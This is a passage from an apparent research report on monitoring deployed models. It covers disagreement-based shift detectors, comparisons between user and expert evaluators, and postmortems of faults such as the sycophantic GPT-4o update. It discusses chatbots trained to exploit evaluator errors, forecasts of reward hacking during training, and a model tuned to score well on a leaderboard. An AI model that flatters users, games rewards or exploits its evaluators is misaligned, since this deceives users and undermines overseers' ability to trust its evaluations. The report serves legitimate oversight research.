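|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patients | 2 patients | 5 patients | 3 patients | 25% |
| New patients | 6 patients | 9 patients | 4 patients | 45% |

Suppose that, in 100 batches of familiar patients, the maximum rate was 30% or lower in 90 batches and 35% or higher in the other ten. A threshold of 35% would give a false alarm on about one familiar batch in ten. The new batch, at 45%, would set off the alarm.

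D3M draws its alternatives separately for each patient, so the disagreement rate largely reflects how unsure the model is. If the model gives a patient an 80% chance of survival, roughly a fifth of the draws will predict death. If the model is confidently wrong about a new kind of patient, almost all the draws will give the same wrong prediction, and D3M will probably miss the error.

### D3M's detection and false-alarm rates

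Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on the same three harmful changes, with these detection rates:

| Data | 10 items | 20 items | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With batches of 200 items, D3M detected nearly every change. Small batches gave unstable results, especially for the heart patients, where the detection rate at 50 items had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across training runs.

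Nguyen and colleagues kept training new versions of D3M until they had ten with a false-positive rate below 10% on unchanged data, and counted only those ten. They also chose D3M's settings partly based on their detection rate on the changed data. A hospital can discard a version that raises too many false alarms on familiar patients, but it can't tune the settings to a change that hasn't happened yet, so its detection rate may well be lower than the one reported.

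The comparison with Detectron is also uneven, because D3M was allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, while the Detectron figures, which Nguyen and colleagues took from Ginsberg and colleagues, were obtained at 5%. Even with this advantage, D3M did worse than Detectron on the heart patients and photographs at both 20 and 50 items.

The most realistic test used the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. The model predicted death within 14 days. In one experiment, it learned from patients admitted before 2018 and made predictions for each half-year up to 2021. Its accuracy hardly fell, so every alarm was a false positive. With a target of 5%, D3M's false-positive rate stayed low, while some methods that compare distributions raised more alarms.

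In the other experiment, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then applied to batches with a growing share of patients over 85. The death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one. Accuracy dropped sharply, and D3M and all the methods compared with it detected the change. Since simpler methods also detected this harmful change, D3M's advantage in these hospitals was that it did not flag a harmless one.

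D3M can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose the base model and its plausible alternatives are each wrong on 15% of familiar patients. If they are wrong on different patients, two of them can differ on 30% of the familiar batch. If no alternative differs from the base model on more than 25% of the new patients, the maximum rate has not risen, so D3M has no increase to detect. This can happen even when some alternatives differ from the base model far more than before. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the detection rate in such cases is about as low as the false-alarm rate. The remedy is a more accurate base model, which leaves less room for disagreement on familiar data.

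### Harmless changes and flawed objectives

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) describe a harmless data shift that would set off a detector like Detectron. The original classifier remains perfect when the data moves into a new region. But another classifier that fits the old data equally well gives different answers in the new region, so the detector finds disagreement and raises an alarm.

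Suppose a hospital's model has learned the correct rule, which is to treat everyone with a temperature above 39°C. All the patients so far have been under 50, so the rule "above 39°C and under 60" fits the records just as well. When older patients arrive, the two rules disagree about every 70-year-old with a temperature above 39°C, although the hospital's model is right about all of them. The disagreement shows that the old records are not enough to tell which rule is correct, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong.

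Amoukou and colleagues also ran Detectron on data from a US health survey. When nothing had changed, it raised an alarm on 66% of batches of 100 people and 88% of batches of 1,000. Its threshold should have kept this rate near 5%, so the calibration evidently failed in this set-up, and Amoukou and colleagues don't explain why. The figures are therefore weak evidence about harmless changes, but they show that a calibrated threshold needs checking on fresh data.

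*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALD, a recent successor that reduces false alarms. It monitors models that classify the rows of a table without any training specific to that table. CALD also trains a model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch, but it then measures how well the model still performs on a small set of familiar items with known labels. If the new batch resembles the familiar data, this training harms the model's performance on the familiar items. If the new batch is very different, the model can learn to contradict its predictions there and still perform well on the familiar items, which CALD treats as a sign of trouble.

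Across 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful changes and was much less likely to react to harmless ones. The theory behind it covers only very severe changes, and its main condition failed on all ten datasets checked. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if users fix the settings in advance, but the main results used settings chosen partly from data known to have changed.

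*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in how Detectron trains its copies. Ideally, Detectron would maximise the number of contradictions, but standard training methods need a smooth objective, and a count isn't smooth. Detectron's substitute rewards a copy for spreading its probability evenly over all the classes the original did not choose, even though a contradiction only requires one of those classes to have the highest probability.

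For example, suppose heart disease has five grades, and a certain kind of patient counts half as much in the familiar data as in the new batch, after weighting. By contradicting the original on these patients, the copy gains more on the new batch than it loses on the familiar data. But the copy best satisfies Detectron's objective by assigning a probability of one-third to the original's grade and one-sixth to each of the other four. The original's grade is still the most probable, so the copy agrees with the original. With K classes, this happens whenever the familiar data's relative weight is between 1/(K − 1) and 1. It can't happen with two classes, because that range is empty.

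Marchant and colleagues' replacement penalises only the probability of the original model's grade, so the copy can put the other two-thirds of its probability on a single grade and contradict the original model. On the heart patients, with all five grades, this raised Detectron's ROC-AUC from 0.82 to 0.91 with ten patients and from 0.91 to 0.98 with 20. The flaw in Detectron's original objective probably causes missed changes more than false alarms, because the calibration runs use the same objective. It doesn't affect Detectron's earlier results on heart patients and tissue slides, which had only two classes, or D3M, which doesn't train models to disagree.

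### Monitoring without fixed batches

Detectron and D3M run one test per batch. A company that checks a new batch every day will eventually get a false alarm, even if each test has a low error rate. Amoukou and colleagues' alternative limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts.

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict how large the first model's errors will be, using items with known answers. This error model doesn't have to be accurate, because it is only used to flag items likely to have large errors. In tests on tabular data, it explained only 10–26% of the variation in error. They then choose a cut-off at which most flagged items do have large errors, and monitor the share of items flagged.

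Suppose that the error model flags 10% of familiar items. Items with large errors account for 8 percentage points of this, and false flags account for the other 2. Later, the model flags 18% of items. The method subtracts the 2 points of expected false flags and perhaps 4 more as a margin for uncertainty, which leaves 12%. It raises an alarm because 12% is more than 9%, the original 8% plus a margin of, say, 1 point. Both margins come from a confidence sequence, a type of confidence interval that is valid at all times simultaneously, so checking the results more often does not add false alarms.

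The guarantee assumes that false flags do not become more common. If the entire eight-point increase came from unusual items that were handled correctly, the alarm would be false. In Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, the assumption held only about half the time, but when it failed, false flags usually rose by less than one percentage point.

On the health survey, the method missed more harmful changes than Detectron but raised far fewer false alarms:

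| New items | Harmful changes detected, Detectron | Precision, Detectron | Harmful changes detected, sequential method | Precision, sequential method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 96% | 39% | 40% | 98% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 40% | 63% | 98% |
| 8,593 | 98% | 40% | 74% | 96% |

About 40% of the changes in this set-up were harmful, so an alarm that always went off would have matched Detectron's precision. The comparison probably favours the sequential method, because Amoukou and colleagues seem to have counted a change as harmful if their own test would have detected it from the true errors.

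They also trained models to predict income in each US state and applied them to the other states over five years. The sequential method detected 48% of harmful changes, needing data from about 430 people on average after the change began. Only 2% of its alarms were false.

### Applying these methods to evaluator tiers

In D3M, the model and its alternatives stay fixed after training, so only the incoming data can change how much they disagree. An alarm therefore points to data drift. The gap between users and experts can also change because the chatbot or the evaluators have changed. A developer could approximate D3M's setup by freezing the versions and prompts of two automated judges and having them score a fixed chatbot's answers to each week's questions.

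D3M's guarantees also depend on the correct label for any given input staying the same, so they do not cover feedback drift. If doctors began to reject answers they used to accept, D3M would raise no alarm because the inputs would still be familiar.

Disagreement also means something different. D3M's alternatives are variations on one model with the same training, so they disagree where that model is unsure. Users and experts differ in what they know, and some disagreement between them is normal. Their different knowledge can help, because a doctor may recognise an error that every variation of one model would make confidently. But if users and doctors already disagree about 30% of answers in an ordinary week, a further rise is harder to detect, much as it is for D3M with a weak base model.

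The most serious difference is that nobody chose D3M's inputs to fool it, even when they were unfamiliar, as older patients are to a hospital's model. Training, by contrast, rewards a chatbot for exploiting an evaluator's errors, including those it makes with high confidence and those that both tiers share.

In a test somewhat closer to this, Marchant and colleagues altered images to make a classifier's true error exceed an upper limit estimated from disagreement. Their own objective found more disagreement than the two older ones in 87.5% of cases when no images were altered and in every case when half were. The older objectives therefore did worst when images were altered to defeat the estimate. However, the attack targeted a fixed classifier's estimated error, and no model was being trained to score well with an evaluator.

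### Setting a threshold from a stable period

Calibration works well for evaluator tiers too. Each week, a developer can measure the gap between tiers using the same method and number of answers, then set the threshold from weeks in which nothing important changed. The developer doesn't need to explain why the tiers disagree, and the threshold accounts for their normal gap.

The number of stable weeks limits how strict the threshold can be. For a threshold set at the α quantile of K calibration runs, the bound on CALD's false-alarm rate is

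α + 1/(K + 1)

The same reasoning applies to weekly gaps if the stable weeks and the new week are interchangeable when nothing has changed. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate for a single check is guaranteed to be at most 6% with 99 stable weeks and at most 10% with 19.

Resampling one week's data many times, as D3M resamples its calibration data, shows how much the gap varies with the choice of answers. It doesn't show how much the gap varies because of holidays, news events or different staff, so the developer still needs data from more weeks. Suppose each of these two sources of variation gives the weekly gap a standard deviation of three points. If the developer allows only for the first and aims for false alarms in 5% of weeks, the threshold would be about five points above the average gap, and false alarms would occur in about 12% of weeks. Testing the threshold on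 stable weeks not used to set it would reveal the problem.

A fixed threshold can also become outdated if the questions get harder. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a self-adjusting threshold. Each week, people relabel about 300 explanations that an automated judge has already assessed. The judge passes if its score is no more than two standard deviations below the average human rater's, where the standard deviation measures how much the raters' scores differ.

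For instance, if the raters average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the judge needs at least 0.72. In a harder week, when the raters average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.08, it needs only 0.54. This avoids penalizing the judge for cases that people also find hard. But careless raters would lower the standard in the same way, so the developer would still need anchor items to check the raters.

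Developers with an upper tier also have trusted verdicts on some of the new items, which D3M lacks. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of labels with many automated predictions. According to the paper, methods without labels typically need large samples and can guarantee a false-alarm rate only by assuming that the model's stated probabilities are accurate. In tests that included monitoring a language model with an automated judge, the combined method was more accurate and timely than existing methods, both those that use labels and those that don't.

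Li combines a cheap judge and a strong one in a similar way. In one test, quality fell on a single topic in a way the cheap judge could not detect. A monitor that pooled all topics missed the drop, even when the strong judge scored 30% of items. Monitoring each topic separately detected it with the same number of strong-judge scores.

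## Expert warnings and user ratings in deployed AI systems

Companies that run chatbots rarely publish regular scores from users and experts. More often they publish postmortems, accounts of a fault written after it has become public. These can show who noticed the fault first and what the company's evaluations found at the time. The best-known is about the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

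### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

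Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets before release, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced model designers spend time with the model, and some of them said it felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The launch process did not include a sycophancy evaluation.

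The update had good results, but testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because users had liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the chatbot's system prompt that night and on Monday 28 April began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and that the company would give long-term satisfaction more weight. OpenAI later promised to let behaviour and personality problems block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

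OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has since reported that GPT-5's main model did nearly three times as well as GPT-4o on a fixed set of prompts testing for sycophancy. It also reported that in early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. In October 2025, OpenAI added more evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The promise to block launches based on testers' judgment is harder for outsiders to check, because the public doesn't see updates that never launch.

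### What the testers' warning is worth

The testers gave their warning before 24 April, at least three days before OpenAI recognised the problem on 27 April. The offline evaluations had not shown the fault. This is one of the clearest public examples of experts noticing a problem before ordinary evaluations detected it.

It is less clear what the testers noticed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their sources said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and flatter users, and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI mentions earlier discussions of sycophancy but says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took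 place outside the formal test reports. The difference matters because a company might respond to a complaint about tone by adjusting the wording and leaving the flattery in place.

The case also supports listening to experts more clearly than measuring the gap between evaluator tiers. OpenAI does not describe any scores from testers and users on the same answers. The useful signal was the testers' opinion alone, which the company ignored because of users' approval. Charting the gap might have prompted OpenAI to treat that approval as a possible symptom of a problem, but charting the testers' scores alone would probably have shown a problem too.

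Users also disagreed with each other. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily, while OpenAI's most vocal users complained as soon as it launched. An average over a test group can hide a minority who strongly dislike a change, and people who post complaints are not a random sample of users. A developer should therefore track ratings and complaints separately.

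The older version was not a reliable standard either. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, and those included the restored version. Altman had already received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Comparing each update with only the previous version can miss such gradual drift. If each of five updates widened the gap by two points and the alarm required a rise of five, no update would trigger it, even though the gap would grow by ten points in total. Including one fixed, older version in every comparison would reveal the change.

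### When users disliked what experts approved

The disagreement reversed in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. Some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that even people without delusions can form strong bonds with a model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation, compared GPT-5 with the model it replaced. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns over a long conversation. That month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI also let customers choose among several personalities.

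The disagreement rate could have risen in both April and August, while the tier gap would have risen in April and fallen in August. An alarm triggered by any change in the gap would have gone off when the model became safer. We also cannot tell from the sign who was right, because the psychiatrists were judging how the model handled a crisis and many users were judging its warmth.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

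Crowd votes also misled people in April 2025, but for a different reason. Meta had entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental in Chatbot Arena, LMArena's voting site, where it ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. When Meta released the official version, users noticed that it lacked the experimental model's expressive, emoji-filled style.

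LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, with the prompts and answers. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental model's answers in this data were long and heavily formatted. The same article describes the Llama 4 models as promising on standard tests but weak on tasks with long texts. LMArena then added the released version to the site, where it ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

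Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental model for conversation. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena replied that Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena changed its rules. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

The same kind of voter judged two different models, so the fall from second to 32nd is not a tier gap. Voters may simply have enjoyed the experimental model's style, and tests of the released models cannot show whether they overrated it. Experts could check by judging the published pairs without seeing the votes. If experts and voters disagreed on 40% of 2,000 pairs, the 95% margin of error on the tier gap would be about three percentage points, small enough to detect a serious difference.

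### Faults that users noticed before the evaluations

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), by Sam McAllister, describes how users correctly reported problems that the company's evaluations were not sensitive enough to detect. On 5 August 2025, a bug began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could stop the model from considering the most likely next word.

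Some users reported worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. It began to investigate in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. The Decoder (2025) also dates most of the complaints to late August. Engineers made the first fixes between 2 and 4 September. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users whose detailed reports had helped to isolate the bugs. Its benchmarks and safety evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

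The early complaints looked like noise, perhaps because the first bug initially affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. At its peak on 31 August, it affected 16%. If users complained about 1% of normal answers and 10% of affected ones, the overall complaint rate would rise from 1% to only 1.07% at first, then to 2.4% at the peak. Counting complaints separately for each server might have revealed the fault sooner.

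Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, but nobody immediately connected the two. Privacy controls also limited Anthropic engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Any company that wants experts to judge the same answers as users will face this restriction. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

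Users were ahead again in spring 2026, when they complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What internal checks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly lower quality, known before release |
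| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Nothing before release |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Nothing before release; a 3% drop on a broader evaluation later |

Only the second change clearly shows users detecting a problem that a reasonable set of tests had missed. Anthropic knew the first change would slightly reduce quality and accepted that in return for faster answers. Fortune (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, defended this change as a response to users who thought the tool used too many tokens. The broader evaluation would probably have revealed the third fault if Anthropic had run it before release. Whether users notice a fault before evaluations do therefore depends heavily on which evaluations a company chooses to run.

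The second fault also shows why both tiers need to evaluate the same version of a product. Many Anthropic employees used a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce internally. If employees had rated their own sessions, their high scores and the users' low ones would have come from different software. Anthropic now plans to have more employees use the exact public version.

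OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, although no evaluation score collapsed and no training metric spiked. According to The Deep Feed (2026), mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and users and employees noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward for its "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers with creature metaphors. Those answers then entered other training data.

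The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of traffic but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which makes goblins about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. As with Meta's "bye", a word count could confirm the habit once somebody had noticed it. Average ratings might never have revealed it, since a single goblin in an answer can be charming. People who read many answers are better placed to notice the repetition, and a gap between two average scores does not capture that advantage.

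### Complaints with little or nothing behind them

Users also report declines that companies cannot find. Willison (2025) remarks that complaints about degraded models often turn out to be unfounded. The remark appears in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, a note on one of the real faults of August 2025.

In one possible example, from August 2024, many users agreed with a popular Reddit post claiming that Claude had been "dumbed down". The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* compares these complaints to similar ones about ChatGPT a year earlier. Anthropic said that an initial investigation had found no widespread issues and that it had not changed the model or the software that runs it (quoted in Willison, 2024). The complaints were probably a false alarm, but Anthropic's early checks also failed to reproduce the real faults of 2026, which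 came from changes to the product around the model.

OpenAI investigated a similar wave of complaints more thoroughly. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) writes that users increasingly reported worse performance from Codex, the company's coding agent, around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. Neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed a decline. OpenAI moved all its employees to the public set-up and examined more than 100 reports a day, and for a week a group of engineers tested possible explanations.

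The investigation of Codex found several small faults but no single large one. Results were slightly worse on some older hardware, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Evaluations also confirmed that Codex became less accurate when it had to summarise a long conversation repeatedly, and more sessions were reaching that point. Some complaints were therefore justified, although the general impression of a steady decline was not. Users who said that tasks took longer were also partly right. Overall response times had improved, but in some sessions the model retried tasks with increasingly long time limits.

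The investigation may also have missed something. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, traces a further fault to a security change in a Codex release of 1 October 2025 and dates the discovery to January 2026. The change came too late to cause the September complaints, but it could have caused some later ones. If so, anyone who recorded the complaints as a false alarm in October would have had to correct the record in January.

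### Why postmortems cannot give a false-alarm rate

These cases show that testers and users can notice a fault before a company's evaluations detect it. They cannot show how often the same people raise concerns about systems that work well, because companies write postmortems mainly about failures. If OpenAI's testers had felt that an earlier update was slightly off and it had turned out well, nobody would have had much reason to publish their doubts.

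Suppose that a company releases 100 updates and five have serious faults. Its testers had misgivings about four of the five. The table compares testers who often object with testers who rarely do:

| | Testers who often object | Testers who rarely object |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty updates with a warning | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Sound updates with a warning | 26 of 95 | 2 of 95 |
| False-alarm rate | 27% | 2% |
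| Precision | 13% | 67% |

The company would publish the same five postmortems in both cases, and four of them would show that testers had given a warning. A reader could not tell from these documents whether the testers' objections are usually right or whether the testers object to more than a quarter of sound updates.

Even the figure of four in five could be wrong in a real collection of postmortems. When a company heeds a warning and cancels a launch, there is no public failure, so the testers' most successful warnings go uncounted. The writer of a postmortem also knows what went wrong and may search old messages for anything that resembles a warning. For example, a vague comment about tone looks more significant after a scandal over flattery than it did before the launch.

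The Codex investigation and Anthropic's 2024 statement are unusual because they describe warnings that seemed largely or wholly unfounded. Both became public because users had already complained publicly. They show that false alarms happen, but two cases selected for their publicity are not enough to estimate how often. Both also concern users' complaints rather than experts' private doubts.

To measure the rate, a company would have to record each tester's verdict on every update before launch, including updates that turn out to cause no trouble. It would also have to decide in advance what counts as a fault and how long to wait for one. If the company held an update back, someone would have to investigate whether the suspected fault was real.

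Such a record would grow slowly, since OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If four of them had been sound and testers had objected to none of the four, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate would still be 53%. Testers could judge more of the candidate versions that engineers produce before each launch, but there would be no usage data to check their verdicts on versions that never reach users.

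## False alarms, missed alarms and their costs

Postmortems cannot give a false-alarm rate, but a forecast tested on complete training records can. Abahana held back 30% of the 1,920 transitions between checkpoints to test the forecast of reward hacking. That makes 576 test cases, and the reported rates imply these counts for the logistic regression:

| | Reward hacking followed | No reward hacking followed |
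|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 150 |
| No alert | 8 | 388 |

The forecast flagged 30 of the 38 cases of reward hacking, or 79%. It also gave 150 false alerts, so its precision was 30/180, or 16.7%, compared with 6.6% for random alerts. Someone who read only the flagged 31% of cases would have found most of the hacking, but five out of six cases they read would have contained none. Abahana recommends using the forecast to choose which prompts and checkpoints get more judge calls or human review, and not to certify a model.

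ROC-AUC, the headline measure, does not show how many alerts a forecast gives. Abahana also tried a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its ROC-AUC was almost the same (0.813 against 0.821), but it gave only about 17 alerts, of which four were right, and missed the other 34 cases. Much of the difference in alerts probably comes from each model's alarm threshold, which a developer can change.

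Precision also depends on how common the problem is. If an alarm catches a share *s* of real cases and goes off in a share *f* of healthy ones, and a share *b* of all cases are real, then

precision = s b / [s b + f (1 − b)]

Here *s* is 79% and *f* is 150/538, or 28%. Reward hacking was much more common in some of Abahana's training settings than in others. If *s* and *f* were the same in all of them, precision would vary widely:

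| Training setting | Transitions with reward hacking | Precision | False alerts per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most aggressive | 14.5% | 32% | 2 |
| All test cases | 6.6% | 17% | 5 |
| Two gentler settings | 0.8% | 2% | 44 |

If a team makes its training safer, the precision of its alarm will therefore fall, even though the alarm works as well as before.

### When acting on an alarm pays

Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *C* the cost of responding and *L* the loss that the response averts if the alarm is real. The average gain from responding is pL − C, which is positive when

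(L − C) / C > (1 − p) / p

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms per real one. At Abahana's precision it is 5, so a real alarm has to save, after paying for the response, more than five times what a false alarm costs. The same alarm can justify one response and not another, as these invented figures show:

| Response | Cost | Loss averted if the alarm is real | Average gain per alarm |
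|---|---|---|---|
| Second review of one answer | $20 | $600 | +$80 |
| Halting the training run for a week | $100,000 | $150,000 | −$75,000 |

Abahana's alerts concern single prompts, so an alarm for a whole run would have its own precision, but the rule would be the same.

To decide whether a forecast is worth having at all, a developer must also count the cases it misses. Sarlin, in a 2013 working paper for the European Central Bank, proposed a way to score warnings of financial crises that takes account of how rare crises are and how policymakers weigh missed crises against false alarms. The score compares the warning system with the better of two policies that ignore it, which are to act every time and never to act. Applied to Abahana's 576 cases, with the cost of one false alert as the unit, the comparison looks like this:

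| Extra cost of a missed case | Never act | Act on the forecast's alerts | Act on every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 114 | 174 | 538 |
| 10 | 380 | 230 | 538 |
| 50 | 1,900 | 550 | 538 |

The forecast is worth using only if a missed case is between about 5 and 49 times as bad as a false alert. Below that range it is better to ignore the alerts, and above it the team should review everything. At a ratio of 10, the forecast saves 150 of the 380 units that a perfect forecast would save.

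Economic policymakers often accept extra false alarms. *The European Commission's Scoreboard of Macroeconomic Imbalances* reports that the Commission's thresholds are generally lower than a neutral weighting of false and missed alarms would give, so they produce more alarms. Central Banking's *Bar should be lowered for early warnings on currency crises* describes an International Monetary Fund working paper that recommends the same bias for currency crises. This bias is reasonable when a warning leads only to a closer look at a country's finances, but it would be much harder to defend if every warning triggered an expensive intervention.

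### Alarm fatigue

The cost rule assumes that false alarms don't change how people respond to later ones, but in hospitals they do. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that under 23% of intensive-care alarms call for any action. The rest promote alarm fatigue, in which staff become desensitised and respond late, badly or not at all. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* argues that the greatest danger is that staff come to assume without thinking that the next alarm is harmless, rather than that they deliberately dismiss it.

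*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured how intensive-care nurses responded to alarms. Before they received a manual on handling alarms, they investigated and dealt with 39% of them and silenced, delayed or ignored the rest. Afterwards they dealt with 47%. If a development team responded to 47% of its alerts, a forecast that catches 79% of problems would lead to action on only 37% of them. A stricter alarm that caught only 60% of problems would lead to action on more of them if the team always responded.

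*AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites evidence that fatigue increases as the share of false alarms rises from 30% to 70%. In Abahana's test, 83% of the alarms were false. A team that received such alerts every day would probably stop reading them, although engineers using a dashboard work in a quieter setting than nurses on a ward.

Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are a closer parallel, because they come from a predictive model and are meant to arrive early. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used 227,091 hospital visits to test a model that hundreds of US hospitals use. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision ranged from 13% to 26% across the four health systems, and the median warning time ranged from 1.9 to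 10.3 hours before sepsis. The thresholds themselves ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so one copied from another health system could have been far too high or too low.

The ratio of false to true alarms also depends on what the analyst counts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated one model in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays. When they used only the highest score in each stay, the model gave 6 false alerts for every true one. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it gave 24. Clinicians experience something closer to the second figure. A developer who checks only whether the gap alarm went off at some point before a faulty release would similarly understate false alarms, because an alarm that goes off most weeks will nearly always pass that test.

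Muting repeated alerts can hide useful ones. Wong and colleagues found that silencing further alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number, but precision stayed low. In Tuttle and colleagues' analysis, muting lowered the model's ROC-AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing. They suggest that early false alerts were common in patients who later developed sepsis, so muting hid the alerts that came closer to the event. Similarly, a team that muted its gap alarm for a month after a false alarm could miss the effect of an update released that month.

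### How many judgements an alarm needs

Collecting more judgements reduces both kinds of error. To detect a change in the disagreement rate from *p₁* to *p₂* with an 80% chance of success and a 5% false-alarm rate, counting changes in either direction, each period needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

items that both tiers have judged. The first number in the formula sets the false-alarm rate, and the second sets the chance of detection.

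| Change in disagreement rate | Items per period |
|---|---|
| 15% to 30% | 120 |
| 15% to 25% | 250 |
| 15% to 20% | 900 |
| 15% to 17% | 5,300 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many items. Monitoring the tier gap instead doesn't reduce the number needed, since detecting a five-point rise in the gap that accompanied the same rise in disagreement would take about 1,100 items per period. Fewer new items are needed when a long stable history has established the usual disagreement rate. If that rate is known to be 15%, about 430 new items are enough to detect a rise to 20%.

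The price of monitoring depends almost entirely on the upper tier. At the prices Li gives, having a cheap and a strong automated judge score 900 items would cost about $1.60. If experts needed an hour for each item, as they did for comparisons in *GDPval*, the same sample would take one person more than five months of full-time work. Weekly monitoring at this level of detail is therefore realistic with automated judges, while monitoring with human experts can usually detect only large or slow changes.

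Small samples can also make a useful signal look worthless. A developer might check whether changes in the gap predicted changes in A/B tests across past updates. Schultzberg (2026) shows in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* how noise weakens such a relationship. In an example with 200 past changes to a product, an offline evaluation's true effects explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on users. Noise makes up a fifth of the variation in the measured evaluation effects and half of the variation in the measured user effects, so the measured evaluation effects explain only 0.8 × 0.5 × 60% = 24% of the variation in the measured user effects. Subtracting the known noise can recover the true figure. But the relationship can also be weak without much noise, as it was in 183 real tests from the Upworthy Research Archive, where both sides were measured precisely.

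### Repeated checks and the cumulative-sum chart

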